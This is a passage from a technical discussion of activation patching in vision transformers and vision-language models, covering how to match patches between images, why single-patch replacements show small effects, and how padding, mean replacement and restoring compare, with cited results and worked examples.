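Suppose the mug moves by six and a half patches, so that four source tokens have to fill six recipient slots, with two tokens for three slots in each row. If the similarities match parts of the mug from left to right, the left slot receives only the left source token, the right slot receives only the right one, and the middle slot receives half of each. Averaging the two vectors is questionable because the model may never produce such a vector itself. The average is also too short. If two vectors have equal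 length and a cosine similarity of 0.5, their average is 13% shorter than either. Copying only the source token that contributes most avoids both problems, although the two tokens tie in the middle slot of this example.

*Shape-of-You* (2026) uses a more elaborate form of optimal transport, fused Gromov-Wasserstein, which also penalises matching two nearby patches in one image with two that are far apart in the other. It uses this only in training, and at test time it matches patches to their nearest neighbours by cosine similarity.

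### How reliable the matches are

The usual benchmark is SPair-71k, whose test set has 12,234 image pairs in 18 categories. A predicted point counts as correct if its distance from the annotated point is less than a tenth of the longer side of the object's bounding box. For an object ten patches long, this threshold is one patch.

*A Tale of Two Features* (2023) found that DINOv2 matched points much better than the original DINO, but its matches were still sparse and noisy. The paper therefore combined DINOv2 with features from the image generator Stable Diffusion. *Déjà Vu* (2026) gives scores of 55.6% for DINOv2 alone and 64.0% for the combination. *Shape-of-You* reaches 67.9%, and *Geometry Matters* (2026), which trains on matches derived from 3D reconstructions, reaches 73.0%. *MARCO* (2026), which adapts a single DINOv2 encoder, scores highest of these at 87.2%. An unmodified encoder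 therefore gets more than four points in ten wrong, and even MARCO gets about one in eight wrong.

Many of the errors follow a pattern, and one cause is that parts of an object can look alike, such as the points along an animal's tail or the patches on the side of a plain mug. *Deep ViT Features as Dense Visual Descriptors* dealt with this by adding information from neighbouring patches and by using a middle layer, where the features still contain some positional information. On 360 SPair-71k pairs, without the information from neighbours, one type of feature scored 52.3% at layer 9 and 47.1% at the last layer. Using a middle layer is risky when the object has moved, because features that contain positional information favour matches at the same place in the image, where the object no longer is.

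Matching can also confuse a part with its left-right counterpart. Wang gave each model a point on one object and two candidates on the other, the correct part and its counterpart, so chance is 50%. CLIP scored 50.0%, DINOv2 58.6%, DINOv3 64.9% and MARCO 91.4%. LLaVA-1.5 uses a CLIP encoder of the same type, so matching with its encoder features would probably not distinguish left parts from right parts.

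The errors also depend on how the object has moved. DINOv2's accuracy fell to 33.6% when the correct part was on the opposite side of the object's bounding box in the second image, as happens if the object turns around. Wang's figures imply about 70% when the part was on the same side. Matching is therefore much easier when a mug slides along the table than when it turns so that its handle points the other way. *Diffusion Trajectory Modeling for Semantic Correspondence* (2026) reports the same problem with left and right eyes and ears, and leaves it open.

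Newer matchers reduce this problem, and they can remain more accurate at the resolution an intervention needs. MARCO produces a feature map four times finer than the patch grid in each direction. When Wang averaged this map down to one vector per patch, accuracy on the hard cases was still 84.4%, compared with 36.1% for MARCO's features before the refinement step.

Plain backgrounds cause a different error. Cuttano and colleagues found that a DINOv3 feature from one image tends to match the same position in an unrelated image, typically where the second image shows something uniform, such as an empty wall. A researcher matching features on the bare table around the mug would then be matching by index without knowing it.

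To correct this bias, they run the encoder on an image of random noise, find the main directions along which the resulting vectors vary, and remove those directions from the features before comparing images. This improved matching by up to 6.6 percentage points, although for the large DINOv3 model Wang reports an overall gain on SPair-71k of only 1.4 points, from 50.6% to 52.0%. In an intervention, it would make sense to use the corrected features only to choose the pairs and then copy the original activations, since removing the position directions from the copied vectors would be a second intervention. Cuttano and colleagues found that the bias is much weaker in DINOv2.

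Matching has a more basic problem if the features come from the model under study, because it then selects pairs whose vectors are already similar, and replacing a vector with a similar one can't change much. For two vectors of length 1 with cosine similarity s, the distance between them is √(2 − 2s), which is 1.0 for a similarity of 0.5 but only 0.32 for 0.95. A small effect could therefore be a product of the matching rule. It is safer to use a separate encoder, choose the pairs once and keep them for every layer. If the two models have different patch sizes, the researcher can use pixel coordinates to convert positions between them. A separate encoder still makes the errors described above, but it doesn't select pairs for being similar in the activations that the experiment replaces.

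The intervention studies by Lepori, Schaumlöffel, Cui, Tartaglini and their colleagues used masks or images with controlled layouts, rather than feature similarity, to choose counterpart tokens. The case for feature matching in interventions therefore rests on matching benchmarks, which don't measure whether copying activations between matched patches gives sensible results.

### Replacing one property of the object

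Copying whole vectors moves everything in them, including the old location and, if a high-norm patch lies inside the footprint, information about the rest of the image. Lepori and colleagues replaced only part of each vector in the vision transformers they had trained to judge whether objects were the same. For a recipient vector h and a source vector g, the new vector is

h + RᵀMR(g − h)

R is a learned rotation of the vector's coordinates, and M is a learned mask that keeps some of the rotated coordinates and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts both until the replacement changes the model's answer about, for example, an object's colour. Everything outside the chosen subspace still comes from the recipient, including the object's location if the subspace excludes it.

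When an object had four tokens, the same rotation and mask had to work for all of them. During training, Lepori and colleagues also shuffled the four source tokens, so the top-right token of one object could receive information from the bottom-left token of the other. An intervention could then do well only if all four tokens contained the object's colour in the same form. This makes exact matching within the object unnecessary, at least for properties of the whole object.

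The method worked in the early layers of the CLIP and DINOv2 models, where Lepori and colleagues found separate subspaces for shape and colour. From layer 5 onwards, success was at chance or worse. Training can sometimes find a subspace that changes the answer but that the model doesn't normally use, so controls matter. In one control, the researchers copied from the wrong object in the source image. The intervention then did no better than chance, which suggests that the subspaces did contain information about individual objects.

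One version of the experiment also matched positions by object. The image had two pairs of objects, and the model judged whether both pairs showed the same relation. The source object belonged to the other pair, so it was in a different part of the image from the object that received its colour or shape. The subspaces still worked in the early layers. But in about half of these examples, the intervention could also have succeeded by transferring the answer for the whole image. Lepori and colleagues think this may explain why success stayed near 50% in deeper layers.

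The subspace was trained on shuffled tokens, but at test time each token received information from the matching corner of the source object. The results therefore show that the subspace works on matched tokens. They are limited evidence about order because they don't measure how well the subspace works when the tokens are in the wrong order.

### Whether order within the object matters

Schaumlöffel and colleagues tested the effect of token order by shuffling image tokens at the point where they enter the language model. In one test they shuffled the tokens inside an object's mask, and in another they shuffled all the image tokens. They then asked the model for the object's bounding box, or for a list of the objects in the image. A box counted as correct if the area it shared with the true box, divided by the total area the two boxes covered, was above a threshold. The localisation score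 is the average success rate across thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

| Model and task | Original order | Shuffled within the object | All image tokens shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, localisation | 35.34% | 35.30% | 1.90% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, localisation | 46.98% | 45.20% | 0.30% |
| InternVL-3.5-8B, localisation | 72.64% | 37.70% | 4.70% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, naming | 58.10% | 58.44% | 62.42% |
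| LLaVA-1.5-13B, naming | 65.30% | 65.21% | 67.04% |
| InternVL-3.5-8B, naming | 83.30% | 83.15% | 81.19% |

Shuffling the tokens inside the object only slightly reduced localisation in the LLaVA models, but InternVL lost almost half its localisation score. Schaumlöffel and colleagues describe the drop as slight and conclude that localisation hardly depends on how these tokens are arranged, which fits the LLaVA results but not InternVL's. InternVL's boxes were more accurate before shuffling, so its score could fall further at the strict thresholds. Its object tokens also come from several tiles and a thumbnail, which might make their order more important. The experiment does not directly support either explanation.

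This means that how object tokens are paired probably doesn't matter much for identifying the object. In LLaVA, it hardly matters for the object's bounding box either, so a mask is enough and feature matching would add little. In InternVL, careless pairing alone could halve the localisation score, and the researcher might wrongly blame the object's new location. The tokens were shuffled after the vision encoder had finished, so the results don't show that order is unimportant inside the encoder.

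A second experiment made objects larger. Schaumlöffel and colleagues copied randomly chosen tokens from inside the object into one or two rings of tokens around it. In all three models, the predicted boxes grew. The predictions agreed best with the true box enlarged by one token on each side for one ring, and by two tokens for two rings. Random copying could put an eye below a mouth, but the models still treated the whole area as the object.

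This suggests that the models determine an object's extent mainly from which slots contain tokens that resemble it. If so, a mug copied into columns 9 and 10 should get a bounding box there, regardless of what its vectors contain about columns 3 and 4. But the copied tokens in this experiment were never moved further than the width of the object plus two tokens, so any location information they contained was only slightly wrong. Copying an object from the far side of the image and then asking for its bounding box would be a much harder test.

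## Why replacing one patch often shows little effect

Even with correctly matched positions, replacing the activations of a single patch may barely change the output. In *Beyond Intermediate States*, Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025) overwrote single image tokens in LLaVA models with a filler vector and compared the next-word probabilities before and after. Their measure of the difference is 0 for identical probabilities and at most 1. For most patches it was between 0.000001 and 0.00001, so small that they worried about rounding errors and replaced 3 by 3 blocks of patches instead.

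A patch can be relevant even if replacing it has only a tiny effect. Other patches might contain the same information, the measure might understate a partial effect, or later layers might dilute the change.

### When one patch is enough and when the model needs several

Suppose the mug covers four patches, and the model gives the clean answer only if enough of them have clean activations. A researcher can restore one patch in the corrupted run or disrupt one in the clean run:

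| What the clean answer requires | Recovered by restoring one | Lost by disrupting one |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the four patches | 100% | 0% |
| Any two of the four | 0% | 0% |
| All four | 0% | 100% |

The first and last rows show why Heimersheim and Nanda warn in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that restoring and disrupting are not symmetric, since each can reveal patches the other misses.

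Restoring one patch and disrupting one patch can both show no effect, even when four patches together completely determine the answer. This happens if any two of the four are enough, because restoring one is too little and disrupting one leaves three. A mug might well behave like this if the model can recognise it from any half.

The two directions can also give different rankings of which parts of a model matter most. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) compared their rankings of attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention step, in the language model GPT-2 small. The model had to complete sentences like "John and Mary went out, and John gave the keys to" with the right name. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.92 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names, but 0.51 when it used three different names, so that none appeared twice.

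They also prove that the disagreement is at most the change in the component, times the change in everything that bypasses it, times the maximum curvature of the function that the later layers compute. This bound isn't specific to text, so it is another reason to prefer image pairs with small in-place edits.

In language models, other components also sometimes compensate when one stops working, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that this makes up for about 70% of the loss. If a patch contributed 2.0 to the lead of "left" over "right" and a vision transformer compensated at that rate, disrupting the patch would lower the lead by only 0.6.

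### How the scale can hide a partial effect

Patches can also contribute by degrees. Suppose all four contribute equally, and the probability of the clean answer is

p = sigmoid(8r − 4), with sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

where r is the share of the four patches that the researcher has restored. The expression in brackets is the logit, and each patch adds 2 to it.

| Patches restored | Logit | Share of logit gap recovered | Probability | Share of probability gap recovered |
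|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0% | 1.8% | 0% |
| 1 | −2 | 25% | 11.9% | 10.5% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 50.0% | 50% |
| 3 | 2 | 75% | 88.1% | 89.5% |
| 4 | 4 | 100% | 98.2% | 100% |

The four single-patch effects add up to 100% of the logit gap but only about 42% of the probability gap. A researcher who measured probabilities might therefore conclude that more than half of the effect came from somewhere else. Disrupting one patch instead of restoring it wouldn't help, because that also changes the probability by only 10.5% of the gap. The second and third patches each add 39.5% of the gap, but researchers can't see those increases if they change only one patch at a time.

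Measuring in logits works here because the example makes the patches' contributions add up in logits. In a real model, the attention steps and MLPs are nonlinear too. In the any-two-of-four case, the threshold is inside the network, so no choice of output scale would show the effect of replacing one patch.

### How later layers dilute the change

Suppose a token keeps 80% of its content at each layer and takes the other 20% from corrupted neighbours. If the researcher restores the token once and then lets the model run, the clean share of its content after n layers is 0.8ⁿ. That is 80% after one layer, 51% after three, 26% after six and 7% after twelve.

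This ignores the clean content that flows back from neighbouring tokens. If eight neighbours each take 2.5% of their content from the restored token, the token gets back 0.2 × 0.025 = 0.5 percentage points in the second layer, so it contains 64.5% clean content instead of 64%. The rest of the clean content is still in the network, but it is spread thinly over mostly corrupted tokens, where it may be too weak to change the answer.

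Dilution also weakens late disruptions, because overwriting a patch's slot doesn't affect information that has already spread from it to other tokens. Consistent with this, He, Liang and colleagues (2026) found in *From Token Importance to Conditional Removability* that removing a quarter of the image tokens at layer 8 of the language model caused 31% less error in its final hidden states, on average, than removing the same tokens before the language model. They tested this in LLaVA and Qwen3.5. However, the later removal also left fewer layers in which the error could grow.

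The 80% figure is only a rough assumption. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) estimated that a little under a fifth of an attention block's output comes from other tokens, but it studied text models such as BERT. The rate is also unlikely to be constant. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021) found that patch tokens change mostly in the early layers and the class token mostly in the later ones.

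Multiplying shares across many layers can also give badly wrong results. *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout* (2026) multiplied the attention weights across all 24 layers of DINOv2-L, giving a token's own content and its attention input equal weight. The calculation implied that every token would end up with nearly the same mixture of the whole image, but the model's patch features remain distinct enough for outlining objects and estimating depth. The calculation leaves out the MLPs and the learned factors that scale each layer's contribution. The 26% therefore illustrates how dilution works but isn't a reliable prediction of the size of an effect.

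### Holding a replacement over several layers

One way to counter dilution is to overwrite the same slot at every layer with the vector recorded at that layer. In the example, if a token is restored only once, the content available to the other tokens is 100%, 80%, 64%, 51%, 41% and 33% clean over six layers, equivalent to 3.7 layers of fully clean content. Restoring the token at every layer gives six, or 1.6 times as much.

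The drawback is that each recorded vector also contains information from other patches. Under the same assumption, the clean run's vector after six layers gets 26% of its content from its own patch and 74% from other patches, which were also clean. Holding it therefore inserts information from parts of the image that the researcher didn't mean to restore. As a control, the researcher can hold a patch of bare table next to the mug over the same layers. If that recovers nearly as much, the effect isn't specific to the mug patch.

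The effect also depends on which activations the researcher replaces across layers. Overwriting the residual stream at a token position erases any earlier replacement there, so the earlier replacement matters only through information that attention has already moved to other tokens. Replaced MLP outputs accumulate instead, because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. Zhang and Nanda restored the MLP outputs of adjacent layers together in language models and found a more pronounced peak than when they summed the single-layer effects.

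Results from vision-language models are more mixed. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* used windows of two and four layers because a single layer may understate how long information remains recoverable. It treats a larger score as accumulated recovery, which doesn't imply that every layer in the window does the same thing. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* found the same overall pattern with three-layer windows as with single layers in Qwen3-VL-4B. But the comparison covered one model and replaced activations at the question's text tokens, so it provides little evidence about replacing single patches.

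In *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching*, Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) applied holding to vision transformers. They copied one patch's activations, usually with those of its neighbours, into a run on a blank image and held them there for the first two-thirds of the layers. All other patch tokens kept their blank-image values, so nothing diluted the copied content in those layers. They scored each patch by the model's output for the original image's class.

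They tested the resulting maps by hiding or revealing the highest-scoring pixels first and tracking the class score. On a combined measure, their method beat ten others on three of four large models and came second on the fourth. This supports the method as a whole but doesn't isolate the benefit of holding.

### Replacing patches together

If the mug's patches are redundant, the obvious remedy is to replace all of them in one run. A large joint effect after four small single ones means that the information is spread over the footprint, but it doesn't show how the patches combine. For two patches A and B, the interaction term does:

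interaction = loss(A and B) − loss(A) − loss(B)

Each loss is the fall in the score when the researcher disrupts one or both patches in the clean run, and the interaction is the joint loss minus the two single losses. If either patch is enough, the single losses are 0 and the joint loss is 1, so the interaction is +1. If the model needs both, all three losses are 1 and the interaction is −1. The signs reverse when the researcher restores patches instead. For two of the four patches in the graded example, the interaction is 50 − 10.5 − 10.5 = 29 points in probability but 0 in logits, so an interaction can result entirely from the choice of scale.

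Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured large interactions between attention heads in GPT-2 small. Disrupting the 26 heads that earlier work had linked to the name task lowered the logit difference by 4.75, and disrupting the other 118 lowered it by 1.44. Disrupting all 144 lowered it by only 3.68, less than disrupting the 26 alone, so the interaction is about −2.5. The 118 heads raised the logit difference when the 26 were intact but lowered it when the 26 were disrupted. Patches might not interact this strongly, but the formula applies to any set of activations.

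The main difficulty is the number of combinations. The mug in the LLaVA-1.5 example covered 25 image tokens, which form 300 pairs and about 33.5 million subsets. It helps to group the tokens first, for example into the mug's rows or quarters, and test every combination of groups, because four groups have only 16 subsets.

Researchers can also average a patch's effect over many combinations. The Shapley value, from game theory, is the average change from adding a patch to those already restored, taken over every possible order. In the graded example, restoring the four patches one at a time adds 10.5, 39.5, 39.5 and 10.5 points, so each patch gets 25%. Each would also get 25% if any one patch were enough or if the model needed all four. The Shapley value divides the credit fairly but doesn't show which kind of redundancy is present, so researchers should also report the effects of restoring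 and disrupting each patch alone.

Sampling random orders takes fewer runs than testing all subsets, but it can still take many. For 25 tokens, 100 orders take about 2,400 runs. If any one token is enough to produce the full effect, each token's true value is 4%, and it gets credit only when it comes first in an order. After 100 orders, the typical sampling error is about 2 percentage points, half the true value.

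Wyatt, Willoughby and colleagues (2026) used a related average in *Token Pruning Needs a Protected Sink Token*. They kept a random tenth of the patch tokens, removed the rest, and compared the draws that included a given token with those that didn't. At layer 6 of a 12-layer model, 1,000 draws took as much compute as about 47 ordinary runs, because the first six layers ran only once and the later ones processed few tokens. Replacing activations keeps all the tokens, so 1,000 draws at the same layer would take as much compute as about 500 ordinary runs.

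If the goal is to find a small set that restores the answer, a greedy search needs fewer runs:

1. Restore each candidate token alone and keep the one with the highest recovery score.
2. Restore that token together with each remaining candidate, and keep the best addition.
3. Repeat until the score reaches a chosen level, such as 0.9, or stops improving.

Choosing five of 25 tokens this way takes 25 + 24 + 23 + 22 + 21 = 115 runs. Rescoring the candidates at every step matters because a token's effect depends on which other tokens are changed. He et al. scored the same image tokens twice, once with a quarter of all image tokens removed and once with three-quarters removed. The two rankings correlated at 0.87 in LLaVA and 0.94 in Qwen3.5, but 31% of the tokens in the top quarter differed in LLaVA and 20% in Qwen3.5. They measured changes in one layer's attention output, not in the answer,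 but the results suggest that a single ranking is adequate for a rough map and less reliable for choosing a set.

Greedy search fails when several tokens must be restored together, because restoring any one of them alone doesn't improve the score. Starting with every token restored and removing them one at a time works better in that case. If any one token is enough, both searches end with a single token and don't show that the others would have worked equally well. Repeating the search without the chosen token would reveal them.

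After choosing a set S, the researcher should also test its complement, meaning all the other tokens. Disrupting the complement in the clean run would add nothing, since at a single layer that is equivalent to restoring S. The informative second test is to restore everything except S:

| Restoring S | Restoring everything except S | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High score | Low score | S contains information that the other tokens can't replace |
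| High score | High score | Either group is enough |
| Low score | High score | The model doesn't need S when the other tokens are clean |
| Low score | Low score | The model needs tokens from both groups |

S can still matter when a low score is followed by a high one. If S is one of four patches and replacing any two of them restores the answer, the scores are 0 and 1, even though replacing S and any one of the others would be enough.

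### What token pruning shows about redundancy

Much of the direct evidence on patch redundancy comes from attempts to make models faster. *Not All Patches are What You Need* (2022) removed the patch tokens that received the least attention from the class token, at layers 4, 7 and 10. Its most aggressive setting kept half of them each time, leaving one-eighth at the end. Other methods merge similar tokens into one. Neither approach would be practical if most patches contained essential information missing from all the others.

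Wyatt and colleagues measured the redundancy in DINOv3, using 50,000 photographs and a classifier for 1,000 categories. When they kept only about 40 of the 441 patch tokens, in square blocks, from layer 6 onwards, the model's prediction stayed the same in 52% of draws. The class and register tokens were also kept, and by layer 6 they could have stored information from the removed patches. But the prediction still stayed the same in 49% of draws when the patches were removed before the first layer, where those tokens contain nothing about the image. A small part of a photograph is therefore often enough to classify it. SigLIP 2 was an exception, partly because pruning removed the high-norm patches it relies on.

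When the kept tokens were scattered, the presence of a given token changed the predicted class's probability by 0.02 on average, compared with 0.07–0.21 when they were kept in blocks. Scattered tokens sample most of the image, so one more adds little. The block figures don't isolate the effects of single tokens, though, because a draw that keeps one token usually keeps its neighbours too. Stronger evidence comes from DINOv3, where the average effect fell tenfold when Wyatt and colleagues raised the share of tokens they aimed to keep from 10% to 75%. So a token that matters when few others remain may have almost no measurable effect in a complete image.

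Redundancy has a limit. *Mutual Enhancement Between Global Tokens and Patch Tokens* (2026) tested a model that compresses an image into 441 patch tokens and reconstructs it from them. Removing up to about 211 tokens made little difference to the reconstructions, but their quality collapsed when more were removed. This resembles the any-two-of-four case on a larger scale, since removing a single token has no effect even though the tokens are essential as a group.

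These results make redundancy a plausible explanation for a small effect, but they don't establish it for a particular pair of images. Pruning removes a token, whereas disrupting replaces it with evidence for a different answer. A model might recognise a mug from one remaining patch if the other three are missing, but fail if those three show bare table.

Removing tokens also changes the attention weights of those that remain. If the removed tokens received a share M of the attention, the remaining weights are multiplied by 1/(1 − M), which is 1.1 for M = 0.1 and 10 for M = 0.9. The effect also depends on the task, because many parts of a photograph can reveal its category, but only a few may show whether the mug is to the left of the plate.

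Replacing a patch can also have little effect because the model makes little use of any image token at that layer, rather than because other patches carry the same information. *When Token Pruning is Worse than Random* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) kept a single image token at a given language-model layer and measured how much it raised the probability of the correct answer compared with keeping none. In the early layers of LLaVA-1.5, tokens on important objects scored higher than those on the background. By layer 16, all scores were near zero on MME, a general benchmark, and removing every image token at that layer barely affected performance. On TextVQA, where the model has to read text in the image, this happened at layer 24.

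Beyond that point, the text tokens presumably already contain the information the model needs. Replacing more image tokens would also have little effect, so the researcher should try an earlier layer or replace activations at the text tokens.

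## Choosing between one patch, its neighbours and the whole object

Even in layers where the model still uses the image tokens, the result depends on how many of them the researcher replaces at once. Replacing a single patch tests a precise location but often has no measurable effect, while replacing a whole object usually has a clear effect but doesn't show which part of the object mattered. Padding, which adds one or more rings of neighbouring tokens to the chosen set, can turn a weak effect into a strong one, and the reason isn't always obvious.

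### Copying a patch with its neighbours

Causal Attribution via Activation Patching, the method of Izadi and colleagues, scores each patch for a class such as "mug" by holding its activations in a run on a blank image. In a classifier with 24 layers, the steps are:

1. Run the model on the source image and on a plain white image, and record the activations from both runs.
2. Choose a patch and the eight patches around it.
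3. Set up a recipient run in which these nine positions hold the source image's vectors from layer 1 to layer 16, and all other patch tokens hold the white image's vectors.
4. Recompute the class token at every layer. After layer 16, recompute the nine copied tokens as well.
5. Take the model's probability for the class as the score of the central patch.
6. Repeat this for every patch.

They tried four shapes: the patch alone, a plus shape of five patches, the 3 by 3 window and a 5 by 5 square. The patch alone did worst, and padding it with neighbouring patches helped in all four large models they tested. They argue that one token among so many blank ones provides too little signal.

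That is plausible, but smoothing may also explain it. Windows centred on adjacent patches share six of their nine positions, so padding smooths the map, and a smoother map might score better even if the neighbouring tokens added no evidence. Averaging the single-patch map over 3 by 3 squares would be a simple control for this. A patch just outside the mug can also get a high score because its window contains part of the mug.

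Izadi and colleagues chose the last layer by holding the copied vectors from layer 1 up to a cut-off and moving the cut-off one layer at a time. Results were best at intermediate depths. Early layers contain mostly low-level features, while vectors from the last layers contain a lot of information from the rest of the image. Consistent with this explanation, attention within an object exceeded attention to the rest of the image by the widest margin in the middle layers. The researchers used two thirds of the depth for every model, but the exact value doesn't seem critical because results were stable over a broad range. They compared settings on the same 500 images they used for the main results, so those results may slightly overstate how well the method works.

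Their combined score is the area under the class-score curve for revealing pixels minus the area under the curve for hiding them. Three other measures compare the map with the object's true outline. In each cell below, the first number is for their method and the second is for the best of ten others.

| Model | Combined score | Finding object pixels | Finding background pixels | Top pixel on the object |
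|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | 30.8 / 22.8 | 63.4 / 56.4 | 83.4 / 79.0 | 73.4 / 53.1 |
| CLIP-L | 41.5 / 31.0 | 66.4 / 57.0 | 84.9 / 77.9 | 74.2 / 56.3 |
| DINOv2-L | 37.0 / 28.5 | 52.8 / 50.1 | 76.7 / 77.7 | 41.4 / 45.3 |
| DeiT3-L | 33.3 / 35.8 | 71.2 / 67.3 | 86.9 / 85.6 | 82.8 / 70.3 |

For DINOv2, the method came third on two of the three localisation measures, although both gaps are within the margins of error.

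Comparing activations with pixels suggests why the DINOv2 result was weaker. Izadi and colleagues also pasted each 3 by 3 block of pixels onto the white image and ran the model normally. Pasting activations gave a better combined score in all four models, such as 41.5 against 31.5 in CLIP. (The 31.5 comes from the separate insertion and deletion scores. The combined figure printed for pixel pasting is lower and doesn't match them.) But in DINOv2, pasting pixels put the top-scoring point on the object in 52.3% of images, compared with 41.4% for activations. A background token from the middle of the network may contain information about the object that the background pixels don't. A high score therefore means that the vectors at a position support the class, not necessarily that the object is visible there.

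The blank recipient also limits what the method can test. Because it contains no second mug, the score measures whether a window supports "mug" when nothing competes with it, but not whether a mug on the left would outweigh one on the right.

### Removing an object and the tokens around it

In a vision-language model, the natural unit to intervene on is often the whole object. Neo and colleagues tested how much of an object's information lies in its own image tokens in LLaVA-1.5. They chose photographs containing a small object that was the only one of its kind, with few other annotated objects. They kept only those in which the model identified the object normally but could not identify it when noise covered it.

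They then used mean replacement, swapping the object's tokens at the language model's input for an average image token computed from 50,000 other photographs. The object covered 12.6 tokens on average, and replacing them removed it from 33% of the descriptions that had mentioned it. Also replacing the ring of tokens around the object (33.4 tokens in total) raised this to 72%, and adding a second ring (60 tokens) raised it to 77%. Replacing 60 random tokens removed the object from only 7%, so the number of tokens doesn't explain the result.

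These figures are less precise than they look. The LLaVA-1.5 percentages for object tokens probably come from only 39 images, although 4,318 passed the filters, because all of them, in both descriptions and yes/no questions, are multiples of 1/39. A second model, LLaVA-Phi, shows the same pattern, and its yes/no results fit a sample of 488. It lost 28% of its correct answers without padding, 86% with one ring of padding and 95% with two.

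Adding one ring matters so much partly because the ring is large compared with a small object. It adds 4n + 4 tokens to a square footprint n tokens wide. The four-patch mug gains 12 tokens, which quadruples the set. An object 7 tokens wide gains 32, about two thirds of its own size. The ring may also contain parts of the object that the footprint missed, and information that the encoder moved to neighbouring tokens.

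Schaumlöffel and colleagues used mean replacement on larger objects, which averaged about 46 tokens in LLaVA. The table compares their results for naming objects with Neo and colleagues' results for mentioning objects in descriptions. The last column gives the net fall as a share of the original score.

| Tokens replaced | Neo and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 | Schaumlöffel and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5-7B |
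|---|---|---|
| Object | 33% lost | 67% lost |
| Object and one ring | 72% lost | 81% lost |
| Object and two rings | 77% lost | 82% lost |

For larger objects, replacing only the patches the object covers produces most of the effect, and adding a second ring of neighbouring patches contributes almost nothing in either study. One ring therefore seems a reasonable default for small objects, while for large ones it is more a way to check whether the mask is accurate.

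Schaumlöffel and colleagues also asked the models for bounding boxes and tested smaller sets by leaving out the outermost ring of the object's tokens. The table gives the loss in localisation score, in percentage points.

| Tokens replaced | Share of grid in LLaVA | LLaVA-7B | LLaVA-13B | InternVL-3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interior only | 3% | 3.6 | 3.2 | 0.3 |
| Whole object | 8% | 29.4 | 39.6 | 61.4 |
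| Object and one ring | 14% | 34.6 | 46.4 | 68.9 |
| Object and two rings | 21% | 35.0 | 46.7 | 70.6 |
| Random tokens | 8% | 0.2 | 1.7 | 0.9 |

The drop grew only from 29.4 to 34.6 points when the surrounding ring was removed too, which understates the ring's effect. LLaVA-7B had already fallen from 35.3% to 5.9% without the object's tokens, and removing the ring took away 5.2 of the 5.9 points that remained.

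### Does the border carry the evidence?

The surprising result is in the first row. Replacing the interior, about 17 tokens, lowered LLaVA-7B's score by 3.6 points, while replacing those 17 and the roughly 29 around them lowered it by 29.4. The object's border tokens may carry most of the evidence, or either the interior or the border may be enough alone, so the model fails only when it loses both.

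Replacing only the border would help to separate the two explanations. The loss, b, should be nearly as large as for the whole object if the border contains the evidence, and small if either part is enough. The interaction formula for two sets of patches gives 29.4 − 3.6 − b = 25.8 − b, so a small b would point to redundancy. Schaumlöffel and colleagues don't report b.

The border reading makes geometric sense for localisation, because the border tokens still mark how far the object extends in each direction when the interior is gone. This fits the earlier finding that copying object tokens into surrounding slots enlarged the predicted box.

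The same geometry complicates the missing test. Suppose an object covers 7 by 7 tokens and the model draws a box exactly around the remaining 5 by 5 interior. The overlap score is 25/49 = 0.51, which passes the 0.5 threshold but fails those at 0.7 and 0.9. The localisation score would then be only a third of the maximum, even though the model had found the object. The researcher should therefore also check whether the model can still name it.

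For naming, it's more plausible that either part is enough. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) searched 5,000 photographs, each divided into a 7 by 7 grid, for small regions that kept at least 90% of a convolutional network's confidence. About 30% of the images had more than one such region, with at most one square shared between them. But these are regions of pixels in a different type of model, and they needn't correspond to an interior and a border.

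InternVL allows a closer comparison because each object appears in both the tiles and the thumbnail. Replacing the object's tokens lowered naming by 9.5 points when done only in the thumbnail and by 6.6 when done only in the tiles. Replacing them in both lowered it by 50.1 points, 34 more than the two separate losses combined. Schaumlöffel and colleagues describe the two views as synergistic rather than redundant, but the naming results look a lot like redundancy. For localisation, the thumbnail matters much more than the tiles. Replacing the object's tokens lowered localisation by 36.4 points in the thumbnail alone, 9.7 in the tiles alone and 61.4 in both.

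The number of tokens replaced could also explain the result, because the border contains more tokens than the interior. The model may need a certain number of object tokens, wherever they are. If it needed 20 of the 46, for example, it would still work after losing the 17 interior tokens but fail after losing the 29 border tokens, just as the border reading predicts. Replacing only 17 border tokens would be a fairer test.

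Results also depend on how the object is defined. *CIRCUITPROBE* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied mean replacement to video models and counted a patch as part of the object only if it lay completely inside the bounding box. For a rectangular object, this is close to what Schaumlöffel and colleagues call the interior. Yet replacing these tokens in LLaVA-NeXT's video version made it fail on 83% of the open-ended questions it had originally answered correctly, compared with 7% for a larger random set. Adding one ring of surrounding patches raised the failure rate to 88%, and adding two raised it to 93%. The initial effect was probably large because a box around a round or irregular object contains most of its outline, so the replaced tokens included many from the border. Results for different set sizes are comparable only if the same rule determines which patches count as the object.

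### Why restoring gives a different answer

Mean replacement, like disrupting, tests whether the model needs the information at a set of positions, while restoring tests whether that information is enough. If the interior and the border are each enough, the two tests give opposite impressions of the interior:

| What the clean answer requires | Mean-replacing the interior | Restoring the interior | Restoring the border |
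|---|---|---|---|
| The border | no loss | no recovery | full recovery |
| Either part | no loss | full recovery | full recovery |

So restoring only the interior distinguishes between the two interpretations that replacing the interior with a mean can't separate. Full recovery would also rule out the version of the less interesting explanation in which 17 tokens are too few. Schaumlöffel and colleagues already made suitable image pairs by painting objects out of photographs, but they used the pairs to copy the outputs of attention heads across the whole prompt. It would be a small extension to copy only the interior image tokens from the run on the original photograph into the run on the painted-out version.

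The two methods also change different information. A mean token contains neither the mug nor the table that would be visible if the mug were gone, so mean replacement removes the mug's identity, colour and location together. With an image pair, the researcher can change just one of these. *How to use and interpret activation patching* makes the same argument for text: overwriting activations with zeros or averages affects every kind of information in them, while a well-chosen pair keeps most of it constant.

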